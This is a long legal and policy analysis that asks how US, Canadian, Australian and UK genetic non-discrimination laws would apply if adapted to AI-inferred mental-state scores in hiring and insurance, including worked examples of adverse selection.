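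A similar limit on acquiring mental-state information would be less effective for an applicant's public posts. An obituary can state the family medical history that GINA protects, so a rule about reading obituaries controls access to it. But ten years of posts about football and cooking may say nothing about the author's mood, so an employer can read them all without acquiring a mental-state attribution and then have a language model produce one.

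### The wellness dispute

Many US employers run wellness programmes, which offer health questionnaires, screenings or coaching and often reward people for taking part. Congress let employers collect genetic information through these programmes if the worker knowingly and voluntarily authorises it in writing. Only the worker and the health professional may see individual results. The employer may receive only totals or averages.

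The dispute was over whether employers could pay workers to answer, since it is doubtful that answering is voluntary if a worker who declines loses a large discount on health insurance. When the EEOC invited comments on its draft rule in 2009, some business groups asked it to let employers reward participation under the existing rules for health plans, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others wanted no payments for programmes that collected genetic information. The EEOC compromised in its final rule of 2010, which let employers pay people to complete a questionnaire but not for the genetic answers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015) repeats the agency's example of an employer who offers $150 for a questionnaire of 100 questions, the last 20 of which concern family history and other genetic information. This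 is lawful if the instructions make clear that people who skip those 20 still get the $150.

GINA counts a spouse's illness as genetic information about the worker, so the 2010 rule stopped employers from paying for information about it. In 2016 the EEOC loosened this rule, allowing a reward of up to 30 per cent of the cost of health cover when a worker or spouse gave medical information to a wellness programme. If cover cost $8,000 a year, a person who declined could be $2,400 worse off than a colleague who agreed. Employers still could not pay for a spouse's genetic test results or for information about children's illnesses.

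AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, sued, arguing that such sums would coerce people into giving up private information and that older workers were more likely to have conditions that a questionnaire would expose. In 2017 a federal district court in Washington ruled that the EEOC had not adequately explained why participation would still be voluntary with a 30 per cent incentive. The court did not decide what percentage would be acceptable. It struck down the incentive provisions with effect from 1 January 2019, to give employers and the EEOC time to adjust.

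The EEOC removed the provisions and in January 2021 proposed allowing only token rewards, such as a water bottle, but it withdrew that proposal within weeks. That left the 2010 rule in place for genetic information, so an employer may reward employees for participating but not for answering genetic questions. For other information, no figure defines "voluntary".

The compromise works because the genetic questions are separate from the others, and a worker can leave them blank. A wellness app that infers mood from sleep, movement and typing has no separate questions to skip. Every hour of data contributes to the estimate, so an employer that rewards workers for using the app also rewards them for supplying the data it needs to infer depression. A legislature could keep the principle by requiring the employer to pay the same reward to users who switch the mood estimate off, provided that the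 app actually stops making it.

The rule on averages would also protect employees less than it appears to. The EEOC accepts that an employer does not violate GINA if a group is so small that an average reveals information about individuals, as long as the employer makes no effort to identify them. Stress scores, unlike genetic results, change from one report to the next. If a team's average stress jumps in the month when one member is going through a divorce, the manager may be able to guess why without any effort.

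### Conditions that a person already has

GINA protects people against predictions about their health but largely leaves their existing illnesses to other laws. An employer does not violate Title II of the Act by acquiring or using non-genetic medical information about a worker's manifested condition, even if the condition has a genetic cause. J. J. Keller's *Medical information that is not genetic information*, a copy of the current regulation, adds that this information is still subject to the limits in the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal law on disability discrimination.

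Under the EEOC's definition, an undiagnosed condition counts as manifested if a health professional with suitable training could reasonably diagnose it, unless the diagnosis would rest principally on genetic information. For example, a person who carries the gene for Huntington's disease is almost certain to develop it, but the disease is not manifested until symptoms appear. After that, GINA no longer protects the person with respect to the disease, but it still protects the genetic test result.

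In *Duignan v. City of Chicago* (2017), the plaintiff said that her psychosis was a symptom of Huntington's disease. The judge concluded that this defeated her claim under GINA, because she was alleging that the city had acted on her actual illness and not on her genetic information. Depression would usually also count as an actual illness rather than genetic information, since a clinician can diagnose it from what the patient reports and does.

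GINA restricts an employer's use of genetic information even when the employee already has a manifested condition. In *Bronsdon v. City of Naples*, a firefighter with high blood pressure and heart disease applied for workers' compensation, and the city refused, citing his family medical history. The city argued that GINA could not apply because he was already ill. The court disagreed because the city had relied on his family history as well as his illness.

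### Whether the information must predict anything

Some courts have narrowed GINA by requiring that family medical history be relevant to the worker's own genetic risk. In *Poore v. Peterbilt of Bristol* (2012), the worker's wife had multiple sclerosis. The court held that her illness was not genetic information about him because it had "no predictive value" for his chance of developing the disease. In *Conner-Goodgame v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2013), the worker's mother had died with AIDS. The court dismissed the worker's claim, reasoning that she could not acquire HIV in the future as a result of her mother's illness.

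The Act's definition covers "a disease or disorder in family members", without requiring that it be inheritable. Some legislators complained during the debates that this was too broad and that the definition should cover only predictive information, but Congress left it unchanged. When employers' groups later asked the EEOC to add the word "inheritable", the agency refused, partly because employers and investigators would then have to work out which diseases have a genetic basis. As of July 2026, the definition in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, still did not include the word.

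The Act's text and history favour the workers over the narrow reading in *Poore* and *Conner-Goodgame*, which are trial court decisions that do not bind other courts. The narrow reading has some support in the Act's purpose. A Senate report explained that Congress included family history because employers could use it as a surrogate for a genetic trait, and the EEOC has described GINA as primarily protecting people whom employers believe to be at increased risk. But the report also explained that Congress included spouses and adopted children because an employer might discriminate against a worker over the cost of a relative's care, and that reason applies fully to a wife with multiple sclerosis. The Atlas Logistics ruling is also hard to reconcile with the narrow reading, because it applied the Act to a swab that was taken to identify a culprit and predicted nothing about anyone's health.

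A predictive-value requirement would do more damage in a law on inferred mental states than in genetic law. An applicant whose voice was flat because of a cold would have to show that the software's score was actually informative about the applicant's mind. Employers would therefore be better protected if they used less accurate software. To avoid this, a legislature could state that the law covers a score whether or not it is accurate or predicts anything.

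### The same statute with mental states in it

With "mental-state attribution" in place of "genetic information", and without the rules on relatives, the core of Title II would read roughly like this:

1. An employer may not reject, dismiss or otherwise disadvantage a person because of a mental-state attribution about that person.
2. An employer may not request, require or purchase such an attribution, unless an exception applies.
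3. An employer must keep any attribution that it holds in a confidential medical file.
4. An employer does not break these rules by using medical information, other than an attribution, about a disorder that the person already has.

Much of GINA's approach would also protect a job applicant whom a vendor scored as "emotionally unstable". The employer would break the purchase ban by paying for the score, and the use ban by rejecting the applicant because of it. It could not avoid the law by using a recruitment agency. Under the EEOC's reading of GINA, an employer who tells an agency not to send candidates with a certain family history is liable, and so is the agency. Both would likewise be liable if the employer told the agency to send only candidates whom software rated "emotionally stable".

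The vendor could still lawfully sell the score to the disability insurer. The confidentiality rule binds employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. A software company is covered only if it also recruits workers or acts as the employer's agent, and it does not act for the employer when it sells a score to an insurer.

The acquisition ban would also not cover an employer that used a freely available voice model to score its own interview recordings, because the employer would have requested only an ordinary interview and purchased nothing. The EEOC has already interpreted "request" to include some internet searches, and a regulator might extend the term again, but a search finds existing information, while the model generates new information. A legislature could settle the question by adding "generate" to the verbs in the ban.

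That addition would create its own problem with general-purpose chatbots. A recruiter might paste in a cover letter and ask only whether the applicant meets the job requirements, and the chatbot might add that the writer seems anxious. A sensible test, based on the EEOC's approach to requests, is whether the recruiter's question was likely to produce such a remark. "Would this person cope under pressure?" probably was, but "Does this person have a forklift licence?" was not. Either way, the recruiter could not lawfully act on the remark.

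The fourth rule is the hardest to apply to AI inferences. In genetics, the test result and the disease are separate facts, and a person can have either without the other. A voice score for depression is a claim about the disease itself. Read literally, the substituted statute would protect the score, because the score is an attribution, but not a doctor's note recording the same depression. The employer could then defend itself by saying it had acted on the note, or on what the applicant said in the interview. If a court instead followed the purpose of GINA's exclusion, which was to leave present illness to other laws, the score would lose protection too.

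On that second reading, protection would depend on the label the software assigned. The statute would cover "emotionally unstable", because that describes a temperament rather than a disease, but not "moderate depression" computed from the same recording. An employer would have reason to argue that its software had correctly detected an illness, and the applicant would have reason to deny being ill. Applicants whose depression the software had identified correctly would have the least protection and would have to rely on the ADA.

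## How genetic underwriting bans work, and which insurance they leave out

In the applicant's case, the vendor could lawfully sell its score to a disability insurer because Title II of GINA applies only to employment and Title I applies only to health insurers.

### What Title I forbids

Like the employment rules, Title I covers relatives' illnesses as well as a person's own test results. A health insurer may not refuse cover or change a premium because of this information, and may not ask anyone to take a genetic test. The rules apply to both individual and group policies. According to *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination*, the insurer may still request a test that is relevant to a coverage decision. For example, if a cancer drug works only in patients with a certain mutation, the insurer may want proof of the mutation before it pays.

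Title I also excludes manifested conditions. A health insurer may not charge a healthy woman more because she carries a harmful BRCA1 mutation, but if she develops breast cancer, GINA does not stop the insurer from taking the cancer into account. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 later closed most of that gap by forbidding insurers in the individual and small-employer markets to refuse people or charge them more because of their health. Most US health insurers therefore have little use for a depression score when deciding whom to cover and what to charge.

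### The insurance that Congress left out

GINA does not apply to life insurance, disability insurance or long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. The usual argument for treating these policies differently is that people need health insurance to get medical care, whereas the other policies mainly pay out money, and the buyer often chooses how much, so their insurers are more exposed to adverse selection. Life insurers have long maintained that they need the same information about risk as the applicant, as a University of Iowa law professor noted in a letter to a committee of state insurance legislators (Prince, 2025).

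Inferred mental states would matter most in life and disability insurance. Depression can keep a person off work for months, which is what disability insurance covers, and life insurers have reason to consider the risk of suicide. GINA covers neither kind of insurance, so a mental-state law with the same coverage would leave out the insurers with the most reason to buy these inferences.

### Weak laws in half the states

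US states can restrict the insurers that GINA leaves out, and about half have done so in some way. *The Problems with Patchwork* (Anderson, Lewis and Prince, 2021) reports a survey of all 50 states. Law students completed a questionnaire on each state's statutes in 2018, other students checked the answers, and two of the authors then reread every statute cited. Twenty-one states had rules on genetic information in life insurance, 18 in disability insurance and 14 in long-term care insurance.

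Most of these rules are weak. Only one state barred life insurers from using any genetic information. Seven allowed its use if the insurer had actuarial justification, meaning evidence that the information predicts claims. Such a rule protects a person whose mutation the insurer has misunderstood, which Horiuchi calls the error pathway, but not a person whose mutation does shorten lives, which Horiuchi calls the success pathway.

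Eleven states required life insurers to get the applicant's consent, a rule that Prince considers close to useless on its own. Life insurers do not consider applicants who refuse. One company's form has the applicant acknowledge that, without a signature, the company "may not be able to process my application". Likewise, if an insurer needed only a signature before scoring a recorded telephone interview for depression, anyone who wanted the policy would sign.

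Florida was the only state with a full ban. In March 2020 its legislature voted, by 152 to 4 across both chambers, to stop life, long-term care and disability insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide whom to cover. The insurers also may not request test results, according to the Florida Institute for Pediatric Rare Diseases' *Protecting Genetic Information in Insurance* (2026). They may still use genetic information that forms part of a diagnosis. Life insurers had opposed the bill, arguing that it could raise prices and reduce choice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *A Closer Look at Genetic Data Privacy and Nondiscrimination in 2020* (2020).

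California followed on 30 September 2026, when its governor signed a bill on life and disability insurance. The text on GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026) forbids these insurers to request genetic information or to base an adverse underwriting decision on it "in whole or in part". It makes an exception for test results that help the applicant. For example, if an applicant's medical record mentions a father with Huntington's disease but also includes a test showing that the applicant did not inherit the gene, the insurer may, with the applicant's written consent, use the test to rule out the risk. It may not use results from a test that the applicant ordered directly from a company. Most California laws take effect on the first of January after the governor signs them.

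The California Department of Insurance (2026) described the bill as protecting "asymptomatic consumers". That limit makes sense for genes, because a person can carry a harmful variant and stay healthy for decades. A law on mental states with the same limit would share a flaw with GINA, which doesn't cover illness a person already has.

State legislators have also been drafting a model law for other states to copy. Prince objected to the October 2025 draft because its central clause says a life insurer shall not "cancel" cover based solely on genetic information. An insurer could obey that clause and still turn down every new applicant with a harmful mutation. The word "solely" weakens the clause further, because an insurer could also cite the applicant's cholesterol. Prince preferred a version that forbids insurers to deny, cancel or limit cover, or charge more for it, based "in whole or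 in part" on genetic information. The American Society of Human Genetics was still commenting on the draft in February 2026, when it wrote in support of extending GINA's protections to more types of insurance (ASHG, 2026).

### Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 covers contracts in general rather than listing types of insurance, so disability insurers must obey it just as health insurers do. Nobody may require a person to take a genetic test or disclose the results of one, and anyone who wants to collect or use a result must get the person's explicit written consent (Rud and Uberoi, 2025, *How Old Are You, Actuarily?*).

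The Act is also a criminal law, with a maximum penalty of a fine of one million Canadian dollars and five years in prison. The provinces normally regulate insurance contracts, so the federal Parliament could pass the ban only by relying on its power over criminal law. Quebec's government argued that Parliament had exceeded that power, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act in 2020 by five votes to four.

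The Act's main weakness is that it lets insurers use a test result with the applicant's consent. They cannot demand a result, but Rud and Uberoi point out that applicants who do not know their rights may feel they have to agree to share one. The insurer needs consent only from the person who took the test, so if a mother shares her result when she applies for a policy, the insurer could use it to estimate her children's risk without asking them. Rud and Uberoi do not know whether insurers do this, because underwriting is opaque.

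Australia's life insurance industry first restricted itself, through a voluntary moratorium that began in 2019. Insurers agreed not to ask for genetic test results unless the applicant wanted cover above set limits. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) gives these limits as 500,000 Australian dollars for death or total permanent disability, 200,000 for critical illness and 4,000 a month for income protection. In 2023, researchers at Monash University concluded that the moratorium was not preventing genetic discrimination.

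Parliament replaced it with a statute that has no such limits and came into force on 8 October 2026. Under the Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026), an insurer breaks the law if it makes a decision based on underwriting for which anyone, including an outside firm that helped, solicited or used protected genetic information. This applies even if the information did not change the result, so a regulator does not have to prove that it did.

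Consent matters much less in the Australian law than in the Canadian one. An insurer may use a genetic result only if the applicant volunteered it, agreed in writing to its use and is no worse off for it. Applicants can therefore offer a favourable result, but they cannot consent to an unfavourable one being used against them. The same rule would work for mental-state scores, but it would put some pressure on applicants to disclose them. If calm applicants could volunteer their scores for a discount, an insurer might draw conclusions about those who did not.

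The United Kingdom still relies on an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers (ABI). According to the UK government's *Code on genetic testing and insurance* (2025), insurers that follow the code never require or pressure anyone to take a genetic test. They may ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only when the applicant wants more than £500,000 of life insurance. They may not ask for any predictive result for critical illness or income protection policies. Insurers could apply to ask for predictive test results for other conditions, but the government has not received an application.

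A short list of exceptions can still put people off testing. Singapore's partial ban exempts results for Huntington's disease and the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes. The editorial *Protecting against genetic discrimination requires more than a law* (*The Lancet Regional Health – Western Pacific*, 2026) pointed out that people cannot know before a test whether their result will be exempt.

In December 2026, the main regimes compare as follows:

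| Law or code | What it protects | Insurers bound | Main exceptions | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GINA Title I (2008) | Genetic tests and family history | Health | Present illness; tests relevant to a coverage decision | Federal statute |
| Florida (2020) | Genetic test results | Life, disability, long-term care | Diagnoses | State statute |
| California (signed 2026) | Genetic information | Life, disability | Results in medical records that rule out a risk, with consent | State statute with civil penalties |
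| Canada (2017) | Tests of DNA, RNA or chromosomes | All | Results shared with written consent | Criminal law |
| Australia (2026) | Genetic and epigenetic tests, some protein tests | Life, including income protection | Diagnoses; favourable results that the applicant volunteers | Criminal offence and civil penalty |
| UK code | Predictive genetic tests | Those that follow the code | Huntington's disease, for life cover above £500,000 | Voluntary agreement |

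### How vague wording lets insurers use genetic data

Before Congress passed GINA, the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Discrimination* advised legislators that the definition of genetic information would largely determine what insurers and employers could still do. In February 2026, Prince and Theresa Eckel, a law student, published an article in *Science* on the same problem in state insurance law. According to the University of Iowa College of Law (2026), the article argues for clearer and stronger laws and is organized around questions for lawmakers.

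*Genetic Privacy Laws Have Loopholes* (2026), a news summary of the article, lists five weaknesses and recommends a remedy for each:

1. Some definitions cover gene variants but not risk scores that an algorithm calculates from many variants. Legislators should include derived scores.
2. A ban on "unfair discrimination" may allow any price that an insurer can justify with statistics. Legislators should instead ban the use of genetic information outright in specified decisions.
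3. Some laws protect only the applicant's own genetic information, so an insurer could act on a sibling's test. Legislators should include relatives' data.
4. Some laws forbid insurers to cancel a policy but not to refuse one or charge more for it. Legislators should name underwriting and premiums explicitly.
5. Neither applicants nor regulators consistently check what insurers do. Enforcement should not depend on people discovering violations for themselves.

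The second weakness would be the most damaging in a law on mental states. An insurer could probably produce statistics to justify charging flagged applicants more. A ban on "unfair" use of the score would then allow the practice legislators meant to stop.

Prince's letter describes another problem with definitions. The draft model law counts a test result as genetic information only if it concerns a variant that causes a disease or raises the risk of one, and many state laws have similar wording. This leaves out variants that protect against disease, so an insurer could offer a discount to people who have one, and everyone else would pay more. It also leaves out the genetic scores that researchers are now developing for traits such as risk tolerance, drinking or educational attainment, which might interest a life insurer.

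Those trait scores are the closest genetic equivalent to the label "emotionally unstable". Neither the scores nor the label identifies a disease, but an insurer could use either to predict claims. If legislators defined protected mental states only as disorders or the risk of them, vendors could keep selling temperament scores.

### Testing the definitions on substitutes

An insurer that cannot see a genetic test may still learn much the same thing from family history, the oldest substitute. The child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene, so asking about the parent reveals a great deal about the child's risk.

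GINA covers family history, but most of the later laws do not. Florida's definition expressly excludes questions about it, and Canada's Act concerns only tests. Australia's statute protects a relative's test results but not the name of a disease diagnosed in the relative, so a life insurer there may still ask whether an applicant's father has Huntington's disease. The UK code does not prevent insurers from using family history either. An applicant can counter a family history by volunteering a negative test result, but only if they have taken the test.

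Epigenetic age is a newer substitute. Chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA and help switch genes on and off without changing the DNA sequence. Their pattern changes with age, smoking, diet and stress. An epigenetic clock is an algorithm that estimates a person's biological age from this pattern. If a woman of 45 has the pattern typical of someone of 52, this result suggests that she is ageing quickly and may die earlier. Davidson (2023), in *Gene-Centric Laws in the Postgenomic Era*, describes how FOXO Technologies obtained an exclusive licence to use two saliva-based clocks in life insurance.

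Whether a law covers epigenetic age depends on small differences in wording. GINA defines a genetic test as an analysis that detects "genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes". Methyl groups are not obviously any of these, and Davidson concludes that existing US genetic laws leave epigenetic information unprotected. Canada's Act covers tests that analyse DNA for purposes such as predicting disease. Rud and Uberoi expect Canadian courts to apply it to epigenetic clocks because methyl groups sit on the DNA, but they are not certain that estimating someone's age is one of the listed purposes. Australia's statute explicitly covers epigenetic tests, but only if their purpose is to detect genetic variants or predict a person's risk of disease.

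Other tests measure proteins in the blood. Some estimate biological age, much as epigenetic clocks do, but Rud and Uberoi conclude that Canada's Act would not cover them because they do not analyse DNA, RNA or chromosomes. Others measure proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease, sometimes before a person has symptoms. GINA's definition includes protein analyses only if they detect a genotype or mutation, whereas these tests look for signs of the disease itself. Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026) warns that people could lose jobs and insurance because of the gaps in US law.

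Illinois has responded by adding biomarker data to its genetic privacy law from 1 January 2027. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement, the campaign group behind the change, presents it in *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's* as protection against employers and health insurance plans, the same two groups that GINA already binds.

An applicant could argue that a depression score based on speech is a genetic test under Australia's definition, which includes the analysis of "biomarkers" to predict a person's risk of developing a disease. Companies that sell these scores call their products voice biomarkers. A court would probably disagree, because the word appears beside proteins and metabolites in a law about genes, and because the software usually looks for depression that a person has now, not a future risk. The government could settle the question without a new Act, because it can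 add things to the definition by regulation.

Australia's treatment of undiagnosed illness would suit mental states better than GINA's, which can count a condition as manifested even if nobody has diagnosed it. The Australian exception applies only after a doctor treating the person has made a diagnosis based on the person's history, an examination and any relevant investigations. If a mental-state law copied that rule, a depression score would stay protected for an applicant who had never seen a doctor about depression, because software cannot make the required diagnosis.

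Insurers can also get around a ban through medical records, which they routinely request and which may mention a genetic test. Australia's law treats a request for any kind of information that includes genetic information as soliciting genetic information. Regulation Tomorrow reports that Parliament intended this to stop insurers from requesting a person's full medical records when those might contain genetic results. Insurers have to ask narrower questions instead. By contrast, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *SB2799*, would ban life, disability and long-term care insurers from using genetic test results but would not prevent them from accessing an applicant's medical record, so an underwriter who read about a test there would have to ignore it.

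Even the Australian rule would not be enough for mental states, because an ordinary telephone interview contains no score for an insurer to solicit. The law would also need to ban generating one.

Genetic underwriting bans are also harder to apply as insurers increasingly combine many kinds of data. *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks* questions whether special rules for genetic information still make sense when a single prediction draws on both genetic and other data. If a mortality model has 200 inputs and one of them is a genetic score, a ban on decisions based "solely" on genetic information would not apply. A ban covering decisions based on it "in whole or in part" would, but someone would still have to find the genetic score among the other inputs. A mood score could be just as hard to find.

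### HIV tests and domestic violence

Insurers found ways around earlier bans too. In the 1980s, California barred insurers from using HIV antibody tests to decide whom to cover. Some insurers instead counted applicants' T-cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The District of Columbia passed a broader ban in 1986, and most life insurers stopped selling individual policies there until the District relaxed the ban a few years later.

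In the 1990s, many states barred insurers from refusing to cover people because they had suffered domestic violence. These laws generally still let insurers consider medical conditions, including those the violence had caused, so a disability insurer could charge a woman more if she had developed depression after her husband beat her.

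## Whether insurers could bear a ban on inferred mental states

Insurers have warned that bans on using genetic information could damage their markets as the District of Columbia's ban on HIV tests did. Robert Green, a genetics researcher at Harvard, once told insurance executives that people who learn they carry a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease tend to buy long-term care insurance. Some of the executives said this was "going to put us out of business", as Schultz (2013) reported in *It's Legal For Some Insurers To Discriminate Based On Genes*.

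### Fair prices and the risk of a spiral

The first of insurers' two arguments against underwriting bans is actuarial fairness, the idea that customers should pay prices that match their expected claims. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, calls this a basic principle of insurance in *Protective Genetic Variants* (2017). Lombardo (2018), in *The Impact of Genetic Testing on Life Insurance Mortality*, points out that age and sex at birth are among the most common ways to classify risk, even though people don't choose them any more than they choose their genes.

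The other argument is that adverse selection could make insurance unaffordable. Suppose 1,000 people want the same one-year policy. Of these, 900 are low risks, who will cost the insurer an average of $100 each in claims, and 100 are high risks, who will cost an average of $300 each. Ignoring expenses and profit, an insurer that can tell the two groups apart charges low risks $100 and high risks $300. If a ban forces it to charge everyone the same price, it has to collect $120,000 ($90,000 + $30,000) from 1,000 people, or $120 each.

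Low-risk customers now pay $20 more than they cost the insurer. If 180 of them drop the policy, the remaining 720 low-risk and 100 high-risk customers cost $102,000, and the price rises to about $124. That may drive out more low-risk customers and raise the price again. If they all left, the price would reach $300.

The price keeps rising only if each increase drives out enough low-risk customers to cause another. People will usually pay more than their expected claims, because they prefer a known premium to the chance of a large loss. If all 720 remaining low-risk customers would pay up to $130, the price stays at $124. But if 220 of them would pay no more than $122, they leave too, and the price rises to $133.

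When everyone buys the same amount of cover, the price is

low-risk cost + (share of high risks among buyers × difference in cost between high and low risks).

A ban therefore has little effect when high risks are rare or cost only slightly more than other people. It has a much larger effect if high risks respond by buying extra cover:

| Buyers | Price per policy |
| --- | --- |
| 900 low risks, 100 high risks | $120 |
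| 720 low risks, 100 high risks | $124 |
| 500 low risks, 100 high risks | $133 |
| 999 low risks, 1 high risk | $100.20 |
| 900 low risks, 100 high risks who each buy ten policies | $205 |

### What people do when they learn their genetic risk

Genetic tests lead to adverse selection only if people act on the results. Zick, Mathews and colleagues (2005) examined this in *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing*, using a randomised trial. They analysed 148 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's. Some learned which variants of the APOE gene they carried; one variant raises the risk of the disease. The others received only a risk estimate based on their sex and family history.

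Over the next year, about 17 per cent of those who learned they had the risky variant changed their long-term care insurance, compared with 2 per cent of those who learned they did not have it and 4 per cent of those who received no genetic result. Each group had about 50 people, so these percentages represent roughly eight, one and two people. Zick and colleagues called the finding only suggestive. They found no significant differences in purchases of life, health or disability insurance.

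In a second trial, everyone received their APOE result. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) found that 24 per cent of people with the risky variant increased their long-term care cover or planned to, compared with 9 per cent of people with two copies of the most common variant. The participants all had a close relative with Alzheimer's, so the general public would probably respond less. A later review, *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, reports that among people with the risky variant, only those who had put themselves forward for the study intended to change their cover.

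Huntington's disease provides a sharper test, because people who carry the gene can expect to need years of care. In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) studied about 1,000 people who had a parent with the disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined. About 25 per cent of them owned long-term care insurance, compared with 10 per cent of the general population. Close to 50 per cent of those who later took the test and learned that they carried the gene owned it. This group was small, and the researchers had to infer the test results from people's later symptoms or answers. Still, chance decides which children inherit the gene, so differences in wealth or caution are unlikely to explain why carriers bought more insurance than people who tested negative.

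Oster and colleagues also modelled a single insurer that offers everyone the same policy. When high-risk people are rare, the insurer makes the most money by selling to everyone for about $1,350 a year. Once they exceed about 2.5 to 3 per cent of the population, it makes more by charging over $1,700, which only high-risk people will pay. A ban then helps nobody, because high-risk people pay the full cost of their risk and low-risk people go without cover. However, the researchers estimated that even if everyone eligible took the relevant genetic tests, high-risk people would make up only about 0.1 per cent of the population. They described these calculations as much more speculative than their findings about who bought insurance.

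### What actuaries forecast and what happened

Three years before Canada passed its ban, the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2014) warned that term life insurance premiums could rise by 30 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women. The forecast came from a model by Bob Howard, a former president of the institute. Macdonald notes in *Genetic testing and actuarial science* (2024) that Howard assumed people with bad test results would buy ten times the average amount of cover. In the example above, the same assumption raises the price from $120 to $205.

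Few people are likely to buy that much insurance. Macdonald distinguishes people who insure against ordinary needs from people who borrow or invest heavily to gamble on an early death, and doubts that anyone could use genetic tests to gamble this way successfully.

Lombardo, who works for Munich Re, adapted Howard's model to the United States. He assumed that one person in 30 takes a genetic test each year and that people with bad results initially buy an average of $700,000 of cover. In the model, claims on new policies rose by 4 to 8 per cent, or by 5 to 10 per cent if insurers also lost access to family history. Halving both the testing rate and the amount of cover cut the increase by three-quarters.

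An economics professor in The Conversation's *Why insurers are wrong about Canada's genetic non-discrimination law* (2017) called large price rises "highly unlikely". They would require, among other things, that a significant share of life insurance applicants had taken tests and knew they carried genes for fatal diseases. HIV in 1986 came closer to meeting such a condition, because it was usually fatal, it had no effective treatment, and people could take a test to find out whether they had it.

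So far, the evidence supports the lower forecasts. Prince found little evidence that premiums rose after genetic bans, and cited Florida as an example. The Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024) looked for evidence of harm to life insurers in countries with similar restrictions and found none. The submissions to its consultation contained none either, although insurers had a strong incentive to provide it.

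Stable prices are weaker evidence if insurers never fully gave up the information. Researchers at McGill University (2024) compared Canadian life insurance application forms from before and after the ban, and concluded that many companies had found ways around it. *Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom* describes annual reports suggesting that genetic information has affected insurance in only a few cases, but those reports cannot include people who bought cover without mentioning a genetic risk. Australia's statutory ban is too recent to provide evidence.

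The Australian Treasury estimated that adverse selection under a total ban would cost the whole industry about A$900,000 a year. It estimated that 21 of 250,000 applicants a year would have Huntington's disease, and that 3 per cent of them, or less than one person a year, would have no diagnosis or family history to disclose. It assumed that these applicants would buy twice the usual death cover. The estimate is probably too low, because it covers only one disease and relies on the number of people already diagnosed, whereas insurers worry about carriers who are still healthy. But even if the cost were ten times higher, it would be only A$36 per application.

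### When the insurer knows more than the applicant

An applicant may know the result of a genetic test when the insurer doesn't, whereas a mental-state score may be known only to the insurer. The disability insurance applicant whom a vendor's software scored as "emotionally unstable" has never seen the score, so it cannot have prompted the application.

In the example of 1,000 people, suppose nobody knows whether they are a low or a high risk. Each person then expects $120 in claims, so the pooled price looks fair and nobody has a reason to leave. If the insurer buys scores, it can charge some people $100 and others $300. Banning the scores returns everyone to $120 without starting a spiral.

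A life insurance lobbyist quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say* described "us knowing what the applicant knows" as the foundation of individually underwritten life insurance. This defence of underwriting supports asking for a test result the applicant has read, but not using an inferred mental-state score the applicant has never seen.

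Taylor and colleagues use "adverse underwriting" for the reverse problem, in which an insurer tests applicants and sets prices by the results without explaining them. People at high risk may then refuse an accurate quote because they don't understand why it is so high, and go without cover. Taylor and colleagues say concern about this one-sided use of information was a major argument for GINA.

Competition gives insurers a better reason to want scores. If one company can identify the 900 low-risk customers and offer them cover for $100, those customers will leave a rival that charges everyone $120, and the rival will be left with the high-risk ones. Each company then needs scores to protect itself from the others, even if applicants know nothing about their own risk. A ban that binds every insurer removes that pressure, but a voluntary code leaves it in place if some insurers ignore the code.

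The usual argument would regain some force if people began to score themselves. Kintsugi's voice models are free to use, and someone whose score suggested early depression could buy disability insurance before noticing any symptoms. Letting applicants see insurers' scores while forbidding insurers to use them could have the same effect. A law that also stopped insurers and their vendors from generating scores would avoid this second problem, because they would have no scores to disclose.

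### When applicants know their own symptoms

Many people with depression don't need software to know that they are ill, so adverse selection is a more serious problem than it is for rare genetic diseases, because depression is common. Oster and colleagues put the frequency of Huntington's at about 1 in 10,000 in white populations. If, hypothetically, high-risk buyers cost $300 each and everyone else costs $100, a condition that rare adds two cents to the pooled price, whereas a condition that affects 8 per cent of buyers adds $16. The 2.5 to 3 per cent threshold for Huntington's doesn't apply directly to depression, because it assumes that high-risk buyers are almost certain to need care. Still, insurers have good reason to worry about a law that would stop them from asking about depression.

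Under a ban on inferred scores, insurers could still ask whether an applicant had received a diagnosis, taken medication or missed work because of depression, and set the price accordingly. A ban on asking about diagnosed illness would go much further, because someone who had just had a third severe episode of depression could buy disability insurance at the standard price, knowing that another was likely.

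Some laws on genetic testing make the same distinction. Australian insurers may still use signs, symptoms and diagnoses, according to the Law Society Journal's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers*. Maryland's ban, in force since October 2025, lets insurers consider an actual medical condition, as the Maryland Insurance Administration explains in *Life Insurance and Disability Income Insurance Cannot Use Genetic Test Results*. The Australian Treasury expected little adverse selection because applicants would still have to disclose diagnoses and family history.

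The hardest case for a ban on scores is an applicant who has symptoms, has never seen a doctor and answers "no" on the form. The insurer doesn't know about the symptoms, but voice software might detect them. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants are depressed and half of them disclose it. Among the other 960 applicants, software with a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 75 per cent would flag 28 of the 40 people with undisclosed depression and 230 people without depression. Only about 11 per cent of the flags would be correct.

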